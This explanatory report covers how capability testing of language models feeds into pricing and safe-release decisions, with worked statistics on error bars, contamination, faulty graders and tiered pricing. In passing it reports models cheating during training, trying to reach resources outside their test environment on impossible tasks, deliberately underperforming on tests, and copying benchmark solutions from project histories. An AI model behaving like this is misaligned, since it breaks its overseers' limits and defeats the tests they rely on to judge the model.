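# How capability measurement informs the pricing of language models and decisions to deploy them safely

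## What is measured, and the two decisions that rest on it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce its own. Recent models also write software, search the web and operate other programs. Because developers train models to predict the next word, it is hard to foresee which tasks a model will manage, according to CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University. People therefore test models with capability assessments, which are any procedures that estimate how well a model can do a kind of task. The most familiar form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers can use to compare many models. Experts can also probe a model by hand or put it through a simulated attack, and researchers can run trials in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it.

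The results inform two decisions. The commercial decision is what a developer should charge for the model and whether a buyer should pay that price. The safety decision is whether the developer may release the model at all, to whom, and with what protections. CSET lists both choosing a model for a task and managing its risks among the uses of evaluation. The same model is tested for both purposes, often in the same weeks before launch. But the two decisions require different numbers, and an error too small to matter to a buyer can reverse a safety judgement.

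### How developers sell the use of a model

Developers meter use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. They charge one rate for input tokens, the text sent to the model, and a higher rate for output tokens, the text it generates. Cached input, which is text already processed and stored, costs much less. The list price is the published price per million tokens before discounts. In its rate card for business customers, OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

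*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A job in which the model reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 2 million cached tokens and writes 30,000 tokens therefore costs 0.2 × $8 + 2 × $0.20 + 0.03 × $40, or $3.20.

A developer usually sells several models in tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from the end of August, runs from Haiku 4.5 at $1 for input and $5 for output, through Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 and Opus 5 at $5 and $25, to Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. Batch processing costs half as much, and customers who need the work done inside the United States pay 10% more. The card covers only list prices, not promotional ones. Rivals' prices also matter. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude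 Fable and Mythos models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 went on sale in November at 20% below the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2 for input and output tokens, but at twice the price for cached tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Many users pay for a subscription and never see a token price. The subscription comes with a usage allowance and limits on how fast they can use it.

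The list price also doesn't determine what a task will cost. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model work longer on a problem, doesn't change the price per token but can raise the number of tokens and so the bill. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 at twice the price of its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a company representative defended the price by promising customers a "lower overall cost per task". That may well be true for some customers, but checking it requires measuring how often each model succeeds and how many tokens it takes to do so.

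### How a developer decides on a release

Before releasing a model, the large developers test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, especially with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes three common approaches. Testers may compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. They may identify a skill that novices need to cause harm but lack, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model supplies it. Or they may simulate a large part of an attack, have some novices attempt it with the model and others without it, and compare how often each group succeeds.

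The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that it set in advance in a published safety framework. A model above the threshold needs stronger safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or restricted access, before the developer deploys it.

Releases often happen in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview to a group of cybersecurity partners and critical infrastructure providers. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would also be sent to the weaker model.

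OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra in September. It was the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capability, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, received it first. OpenAI promised in its announcement that paying ChatGPT users and developers who build on its models would get it within days.

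### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A test before release can examine a model's capability, its behaviour or its safeguards. Capability is what the model can do. Behaviour is what it tends to do when left to work, for example whether it cheats on a task or ignores an instruction that hinders it. Safeguards are the measures that limit harm from a capable model, whatever it can or tends to do. People easily confuse the three because all of them affect what a user sees.

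Anthropic's recent models make the separation unusually clear. Its September 2026 launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but only vetted organisations working in cybersecurity or the life sciences can get Mythos. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, describes the same arrangement for version 5.2, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the two forms of that version cost the same.

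A more capable model can misbehave less. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 in biology and stronger in cyber work than any model it had previously released. Yet Mythos 5.1 was less likely to try to access resources outside its test environment when given an impossible task, and it cheated less during training. This kind of behaviour is a property of the model, so both forms of the model should share it. Anthropic reasoned this way about the previous generation when it measured misbehaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred a similar level for Fable 5.

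Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. In August Anthropic retrained the filter that detects dangerous biology requests to Fable 5, which did not change the model's knowledge of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, the retrained filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

Tests do not always separate capability from a model's other properties. If a model refuses a question about pathogens, its score on a biology test drops, even though it knows as much as before. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to check whether a low score reflects limited capability, refusals, or deliberate underperformance. Its report leaves alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and the strength of new safeguards to other kinds of test.

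### What each decision needs

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of programming tasks that a model works through on its own, Fable 5.1 solved 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9%. Chance may account for part of the gap, but the safeguards probably explain most of it, since Anthropic tested Fable with its safeguards on and gave any tasks the safeguards interrupted to weaker models. Both figures are sound, and 55.8% is the relevant one for Fable's customers, who will have the same safeguards. Someone worried about a user getting around the safeguards should use the Mythos figure, and perhaps assume a higher one, since a determined user may also find better instructions and tools than the testers did.

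| | Price | Safety of release |
|---|---|---|
| Performance that matters | Typical results in ordinary use | The best result a determined user could obtain |
| Point of comparison | Rival models and cheaper tiers | A capability threshold |
| Safeguards during the test | On, as the customer will have them | Off when measuring capability; on when testing the safeguards themselves |
| What else the decision takes into account | Tokens and failed attempts per acceptable result | Severity of the possible harm and strength of the safeguards |
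| Form of the answer | An amount of money, open to revision | Release, release with limits, or no release |

This benchmark is an ordinary coding test, and no developer has set a danger line on it, but suppose one had set the line at 60%. The five-point gap between the two forms would matter little to a buyer, because the new model beats Anthropic's own Opus 5 (52.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3%) on either score. The gap would change the safety decision, though, because a tester would clear the model on the Fable score but not on the Mythos score.

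Published benchmark results do not quite correspond to listed prices. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 reports results at the highest available effort setting unless otherwise noted. Its launch announcement for Fable 5.1 gave medium as the default in the ordinary chat application. A buyer who keeps the default setting may therefore get weaker results than the table reports, and pay less.

### Three ways to be wrong

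Chance error comes from testing on too few tasks. Suppose a model would solve half of all tasks of some kind, and it is tested on 20 of them. About half the time, it will solve 8 or fewer, or 12 or more, so the tester will report 40% or less, or 60% or more, when the true rate is 50%. The usual measure of chance error is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited testing of the same kind would give.

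Anthropic put the uncertainty at 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. Fable 5 scored 24.7% in the company's own run and 21.4% on the public leaderboard, a difference Anthropic attributes to noise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%, too close to Fable 5 to tell which is better. Fable 5.1, at 52.6%, is clearly better than both. Testing on more tasks would reduce the uncertainty.

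Adding more tasks to a test does not reduce bias, which makes scores consistently too high or too low. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. A model that can solve 50 out of 100 questions but has memorised the answers to 10 of the others will score 60 every time. CSET describes a related practice in which developers train models with a particular benchmark in mind because a record score draws attention to a launch.

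Safeguards can lower a model's score. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Fable 5 got a zero for each task that triggered its safeguards. With Fable 5.1, a weaker model took over such tasks and could still earn points. The score rose from 17.1% to 31.4% between the two versions, and some of that rise may come from this change. Fable 5's low score was a fair measure of what customers got, since a blocked task was a failed task for them, but it underestimated what the underlying model could do.

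Invalidity means that the test measures something other than what the decision depends on. A model may correctly answer nearly every question on a multiple-choice biology exam that is free of contamination and long enough to make chance negligible. But if the danger depends on whether a novice with the model's help can carry out delicate laboratory work, the exam doesn't measure that ability. Many people treat scores on school competition mathematics as a sign of general reasoning ability, though CSET notes that many researchers dispute this. A law firm choosing a model would learn little from those scores about how well it handles contracts.

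A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, warns that without construct validity a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Invalidity is probably the hardest error to catch. A standard error indicates how much chance may have affected a score, and a second run with the safeguards off can expose one source of bias. Detecting invalidity requires comparing scores with what happens in real use, and nobody wants to collect that evidence for a biological attack.

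### Who bears the mistake

A wrong price costs the buyer or the seller money. Suppose a firm chose Fable 5.1 over Opus 5 in September because of a benchmark lead that did not carry over to its own work. At 100 million output tokens a month, it paid $5,000 for output when Opus 5 would have been enough at $2,500. A seller who underrates its own model loses money by charging too little. Either can correct the mistake once they notice it.

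A false alarm, which means judging a model to be above a capability threshold when it is below it, harms users and the developer. The launch of Fable 5 gives an idea of how much, although the judgment about the model itself was not a false alarm, since Anthropic's assessments found that it could give a malicious actor significant help. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, and people who wanted to understand a lab result or learn some school biology got a weaker model. Anthropic had expected them to be frustrated, but wrote that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

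Governments can cause the same kind of loss. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that in June the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, and that global access to Fable 5 did not return until two weeks later. Customers went without the model in the meantime, whether or not the danger justified the controls.

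A false clearance is the opposite mistake, judging a model to be below the threshold when it is above it. Much of the harm falls on third parties, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down with the model's help. They may never have used the model and had no part in deciding how carefully to test it. Anthropic said it blocked so many biology requests at first because misuse in that field could be catastrophic, and it chose to wrongly block many requests rather than risk that harm.

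## Estimating a model's capability and the error in the estimate

A test can only sample the work a model will do. A firm that wants to know how often a model can fix faults in its accounting software can't try every fault that will ever arise, so it collects some, runs the model on each, and uses the share the model fixes as an estimate for the rest. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats the questions in a published benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, and the tester wants to estimate the model's average score over that population. Much of the current advice on error in capability assessments comes from this paper, which borrows its methods from older experimental sciences.

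### From a set of tasks to a success rate

The tester begins by choosing tasks that resemble the intended use. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models, does this for fields such as law and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's real work. A firm can match its own needs more closely by sampling its past jobs, provided it doesn't pick only the memorable ones.

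Next the tester sets the configuration, meaning the instructions, the tools, the reasoning effort and the token budget. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the configuration in unusual detail for FrontierMath, its set of 338 very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt and the token limits. The model may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the run ends at 1,000,000.

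Such details can matter more than the choice of model. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems when told to use a Python tool. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that Epoch got 11% from the same model with its own set-up. Both figures may be fair for their configurations, but a reader who sees only the first will think the model much more capable than a reader who sees only the second.

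The model then attempts the tasks and a grader marks each attempt. If the model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose model A solves 128 of 200 tasks, or 64%. The standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36/200), about 3.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the tester should report 64%, with an interval from 57% to 71%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

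This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it gives poor intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For example, if a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, p and its standard error are both zero, which wrongly implies that the model can never do it. A model that succeeds 14% of the time would also fail all 20 attempts in about one test out of twenty. For small tests, and especially for rare successes, the tester should calculate the interval from the exact probabilities instead.

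### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model, B, attempts the same 200 tasks and solves 120, or 60%. The results overlap heavily:

| | B solves it | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 112 | 16 | 128 |
| A fails | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

A leads by four points. If the tester treats the two runs as independent, their standard errors combine to give the lead a standard error of √(3.4² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points. The 95% interval then runs from about -5.5 to +13.5 points, which is too wide to show which of the two is better.

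But the runs aren't independent, since both models were given the same tasks. The paired calculation scores each task by the difference between the models: +1 for the 16 that only A solved, -1 for the 8 that only B solved, and 0 for the other 176. The average difference is still 0.04, but its standard error is √((24/200 − 0.04²)/200), or about 2.4 points. The 95% interval narrows to -0.8 to +8.8 points. Pairing helps because both models find mostly the same tasks hard, so an easy or hard draw of tasks shifts both scores in the same direction, and the shift largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller calls this reduction in error "free" because it requires no further testing.

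Even the paired interval includes zero. An exact calculation supports the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would occur about 15% of the time. A buyer offered both models at the same price should still choose A, because it is more likely to be better, but the evidence is too weak to justify paying much extra for it.

Miller also gives a formula for calculating how many tasks a test needs. A tester would need about 580 tasks with pairing, or about 2,300 without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point lead between models like these at the usual 5% risk of a false positive. Someone comparing scores from two launch announcements usually can't pair them, because pairing requires the result on every task and most developers publish only the average.

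### Related tasks and repeated runs

The calculation so far assumes that the tasks are independent. Benchmarks often break this assumption by asking several questions about one text, or by translating one question into many languages. A model that misunderstands the text may get all of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions, rather than each question, as the unit of sampling. This correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. If the 200 tasks above came from 40 software projects, five from each, and a model always solved all five or none, the test would contain only 40 independent results, and the standard error of A's score would be 7.6 points instead of 3.4.

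A model's score also varies from one run to the next, because models generate text partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment as further causes. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running every task several times and averaging the results reduces this variation. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

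Repeating the same tasks shows more precisely how a model does on them, but adds no new tasks. Repeats of the same task also belong to one cluster, so a tester who counts ten runs of 200 tasks as 2,000 independent results will report far too small an error. Understated errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. At the middle of that range, a published error of 2.4 points should be 4.8.

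### One scale from many benchmarks

No benchmark works for every model. Older models score near zero on the hard ones, newer models score near 100% on the easy ones, and testers rarely run all models on all of them. To compare models anyway, researchers estimate a capability scale, which gives each model a single number inferred from its scores on many benchmarks. A single number is plausible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

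The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, writes it as

logit(score) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + noise.

The logit of a score s is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s). It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below, and it grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. Difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50% on the benchmark, and discrimination determines how fast scores rise around that point. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the whole table of scores.

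Epoch AI uses a version of this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its *Methodology*, two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but discriminations of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so these two scores imply the same capability. If each score were five percentage points too high, the estimate from WeirdML would rise by about 2.6 and the estimate from ARC-AGI by 1.3.

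The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes a 90% interval for every other model relative to those two. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. For each model and benchmark, Epoch takes the best score across effort settings, so the index reflects each model's strongest performance.

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its capability indexes, running the component benchmarks itself and combining the scores with weights. The weights make clear which kinds of work count, but someone has to choose them, and the total can shift when the company replaces a component. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that this year DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming problems, replaced an older coding test in the company's Intelligence Index.

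A single number doesn't show what a model is particularly good at. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, that one number can't fully capture capability. Their fit predicted most scores well, but Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. A general index is therefore a weak guide to any particular skill, including dangerous ones.

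The scale's precision also varies by model. In Zhu's version, which covers 782 models, the median standard error is 0.187 for the least capable fifth and 0.084 for the most capable fifth. The main reason is that laboratories and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. Estimates from public data may be least precise for the models that buyers consider because they are cheap.

### Why order is more reliable than distance

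If three models score 50%, 80% and 95% on a benchmark, the first gap is twice as large as the second in percentage points. In logits, the scores are 0, 1.39 and 2.94, so the second gap is slightly larger, though the models rank in the same order. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the logistic curve the ECI uses to convert scores into capability is likewise a convention, and that other curves can fit the data about as well while spacing the models differently. It finds that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend. It treats benchmark design as a larger problem, because people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of progress.

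A model's estimated capability also depends on the data used. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a refit that uses more benchmarks and a separate entry for each effort setting, and its values differ from Epoch's for the same models.

Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones on Zhu's scale, and six of them showed signs of contamination. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of 496 models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models on the scale enough that, in two of Zhu's three analyses, the estimated fall in prices at constant capability shrank by more than half.

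If leaked questions raise the scores of all recent models by a similar amount, those models keep their order and stay ahead of the old ones, but the gap between the generations widens. A buyer who only wants the best model at a given price can still use the ranking. But a seller who wants to know how much more a better model is worth needs an accurate measure of the gap, and a regulator who wants to know whether a model has passed a threshold needs an accurate measure of where the model stands relative to it.

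### Contaminated questions and wrong answers

None of the intervals above accounts for bias from sources such as contamination. To look for contamination, Zhu checked whether a benchmark behaves the same way for models of similar capability from different years. If it doesn't, the newer models may have seen its questions in training. Zhu could test nine of the ten linking benchmarks this way, and six failed, even after a correction for scores near the maximum. These failures suggest contamination but don't prove it, since models from different years differ in other ways too. Comparing models from before and after each benchmark's publication would be more convincing, but seven of the ten benchmarks are older than almost every model in the data.

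Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Wrong answer keys usually lower scores, because the grader marks correct answers wrong. In June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, Epoch released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. Epoch still uses some results from the old version in the ECI, but rescales them so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. The main set had an error rate of 43%, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.

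### Scores near the top and faulty graders

A benchmark is saturated when most models score near the maximum, which makes it hard to tell from their scores which model is better or by how much. By Epoch's formula, going from 50% to 52% on ARC-AGI takes only 0.4 points of capability, but going from 97% to 99% takes more than 5. An error of two percentage points in the score therefore has a negligible effect on the capability estimate in the middle of the range but a serious one near the top. Zhu counted three benchmarks on which leading models cluster within five percentage points of the maximum, and six on which they cluster within ten.

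The corrected FrontierMath was already close to this point when it was released. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so the standard error of that score is about five points, and even a perfect score would be little more than two standard errors higher.

Most large tests are graded automatically, either by a program that checks the answer or by another language model that judges it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a fault in one such program had caused it to mark correct answers to one problem as wrong. When Epoch regraded the old runs in January 2026, GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 gained credit for that problem. One problem out of 50 is worth two points, half of A's lead over B in the example above.

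Coding benchmarks have a larger problem, because a short set of tests must accept every valid way of writing a program. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, that models often failed. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the tests for at least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, rejected working solutions. If the faulty tests rejected every working solution, even a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the apparent slowdown in progress may have been mostly a limit of the test.

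SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, an automated review flagged 200 of its 731 tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 249. The leading model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the human reviewers considered only 482 sound, so it must have passed at least 100 that they considered broken. Some of those tasks may still be solvable, and some of the passes may come from copied solutions, so it's unclear whether the published score is too high or too low.

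When another language model grades the answers, its mistakes matter most where success is rare. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. A model that succeeds 60% of the time will appear to succeed 61% of the time, a difference too small for a buyer to notice. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time will appear to succeed 14% of the time, which could cause a false alarm in a safety test. The tester can correct for this by having experts regrade a sample of answers and using the results to estimate both of the grader's error rates.

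### Old models and weak settings

A well-run test can still mislead readers who apply its result to a different model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often published research could lead readers to make this mistake. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. A language model then selected 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as medical diagnosis, legal work or programming. For each paper with enough data, they compared the ECI of the most capable model tested with that of the best publicly available model at the time of the test.

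Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4.07 points a year. Of 8,775 papers from 2025, 810 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, though most of these named the model only as "ChatGPT", so their inclusion depends on an assumption about which version they tested.

The gap remained positive under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried, and on two other capability scales, but its size is less certain. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the test, so they assumed the rest ran their tests 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median was 3.52. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers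 report dates far more often than programming researchers do, but 3.52 is probably the safer figure for how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests.

Weak settings can add to the gap. Many recent models can reason at length before answering or use tools such as web search, and testing them without these features may greatly understate what they can do. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts disclosed whether tools were available. Readers therefore often can't tell how much of a poor result is due to the set-up. This matters even more for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance.

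Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. They did not rerun any of the studies, and they don't argue that the results are wrong. A paper that finds GPT-4o mini poor at diagnosis may describe that model accurately, which is useful to a clinic that plans to buy it. But a hospital that relies on an abstract with a general conclusion may turn down a newer model that would do the job, and a regulator may take the same abstract as evidence that current models are too weak to be dangerous.

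## Setting a price from measured capability

A model provider has to charge at least what it costs to serve the customer, and at most what the customer gains by choosing its model over the next best one. Capability assessments mostly help the provider estimate that upper limit.

The floor covers the chips and electricity that each request uses. It excludes the cost of training because that money is already spent, though the developer needs margins above the floor to earn it back. When chips are scarce, the floor also includes what the seller could have earned by serving someone else. In *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026), a product is worth offering to a group of buyers only if r − λc is positive, where r is the expected revenue, c is the amount of scarce resources the request uses, and λ is the current value of each unit of those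 resources in its best other use. For example, the seller should turn down a request that would bring in $0.30 if it would occupy a chip for a minute that other customers would pay $0.36 for.

### What a measured lead is worth

Suppose a buyer gains V dollars from each solved task. Model A solves a share pA of tasks and model B a share pB. One attempt is then worth pA × V on average with A and pB × V with B, so the most the buyer should pay extra for A is

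premium per task = V × (pA − pB).

In the 200-task comparison above, A led by four percentage points. If a solved task is worth $5, A's premium can be at most $0.20 a task, or $10 per million tokens at 20,000 tokens a task. But the 95% interval for the lead ran from -0.8 to +8.8 points, so the interval for the maximum premium runs from -$0.04 to $0.44 a task, or -$2 to $22 per million tokens. With only this test, A's seller can't rule out that A is worth no premium.

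The formula assumes that a failure costs the buyer nothing beyond the attempt. If a failure does damage worth L dollars, for example because nobody notices a wrong figure in a contract, the ceiling becomes (V + L) × (pA − pB). If L is $5, the same four points are worth $0.40.

It also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens per task. If B is priced at $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 per task, it costs $0.20 a task, and A can cost up to $0.40. But if A uses 40,000 tokens per task, its price can be at most $10 per million tokens, the same as B's, even though A is the better model.

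The number of tokens used depends partly on the default reasoning effort, which the seller chooses. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and a user who can accept the default, change it or leave. In this model, the default affects how much reasoning the user buys only if the user values the convenience of not changing it. Tests of two small language models on five mathematics and science benchmarks supported the assumed relation between tokens and accuracy. A seller who wants to set prices this way needs success rates at several effort settings, not just a single headline score.

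### The cost of a wrong price

Buyers gain different amounts from a solved task. Suppose the gains are spread evenly from $0 to $10, averaging $5, and that A costs no more to serve than B. If A's true lead is four points, a premium of $0.20 brings in the most money, and the half of buyers who gain more than $5 pay it. The table shows what happens when the seller misjudges the lead and sets the best premium for its mistaken estimate.

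| Lead the seller believes in | Premium per task | Buyers who pay it | Premium income per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $0.10 | 75% | $75 |
| 4 points (correct) | $0.20 | 50% | $100 |
| 5 points | $0.25 | 37.5% | $94 |
| 6 points | $0.30 | 25% | $75 |
| 8.8 points | $0.44 | none | $0 |

A one-point error costs the seller about 6% of the premium income, and a two-point error in either direction costs 25%, because underpricing brings in less on each sale and overpricing loses customers. A seller who based the price on the top of the interval would sell nothing, since even the keenest buyer gains only $0.40 from a four-point lead.

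When customers reject A, the seller still earns money from them if B is its own cheaper model, but loses all their spending if B belongs to a rival. A seller unsure of its lead over a rival therefore has reason to price low. The table also assumes that buyers know the true lead. At first, many rely on the same published scores as the seller, so an inflated score may support an inflated price until they have tried the model on their own work.

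Real buyers may be less sensitive to price than this. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that even very large price differences don't fully shift demand. Expensive proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic remained heavily used, while cheap open models also handled large volumes. The study concludes that people use proprietary models for the high-value tasks. This is plausible, but the study compares price with usage and doesn't measure what the tasks were worth to the people who paid for them.

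### Several versions for different buyers

A seller with one price must choose between charging a few buyers a lot and charging many buyers a little. It can earn more by offering several versions. Suppose a free model solves 50% of tasks, a seller's small model solves 60%, and its large model solves 64%. Each task costs the seller $0.05 to serve with the small model and $0.15 with the large one. For every buyer who gains $10 from a solved task, ten gain $2, and each buyer has one task.

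| Offer | Who buys | Profit from the eleven buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Large model at $1.40 | The high-value buyer | $1.25 |
| Large model at $0.28 | Everyone | $1.43 |
| Small model at $0.20 | Everyone | $1.65 |
| Small model at $0.20, large model at $0.60 | Everyone, with the high-value buyer choosing the large model | $1.95 |

The high-value buyer would pay $1.40 for the large model if it were the only model on offer. With the small model available at $0.20, the seller can charge only $0.40 more for the large one, which is the value of its extra four points. If the large model really leads by only two points, the high-value buyer will find this out and switch to the small model, and the profit will fall back to $1.65. A seller pricing its own tiers therefore needs to measure the gap between its models as carefully as the gap to its rivals.

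Anthropic's current price list follows this pattern. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, half as much as Fable 5.2, and Franzen reports that Anthropic recommends it for most coding and knowledge work. Anthropic also offers a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. This separates buyers who are in a hurry from those who aren't, with no difference in capability.

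Subscriptions can separate buyers by how much they use. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's plans, from $20 to $200 a month, gave access to the same family of models but different amounts of computing. OpenAI's plans differed in both allowance and models, and only its $200 tier included advanced reasoning.

### A formal model of the price list

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the most profitable price list for a seller without competitors. In their main example, the quality of the model's answer to a task is

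v = x^α × y^β × (b + z)^γ,

where x is the number of input tokens, y the number of output tokens, z the number of tokens used to fine-tune the model (train it further on the buyer's data), and b the quality of the model before fine-tuning. The exponents add up to less than one, so each further token helps less than the one before.

Buyers have many tasks of different value, and the seller can't see those values. The pricing problem is manageable because a single number, θ, summarises everything about a buyer that matters for the price. If a buyer has a share s of all possible tasks and each is worth w, then θ = w × s^(1−α−β). A firm with a few very valuable tasks can have the same θ as a firm with many less valuable ones, in which case both will choose the same plan.

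The seller knows only how θ is distributed across buyers. A cheap plan for small buyers also tempts large ones, so serving a small buyer costs the seller some revenue from everyone above. Bergemann and colleagues subtract this loss from θ to get the buyer's "virtual value",

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where F(θ) is the share of buyers below θ and f(θ) is the density of buyers at θ. The seller serves only buyers whose virtual value is positive. Each of them pays an upfront fee and a price per token equal to the serving cost multiplied by θ/φ(θ).

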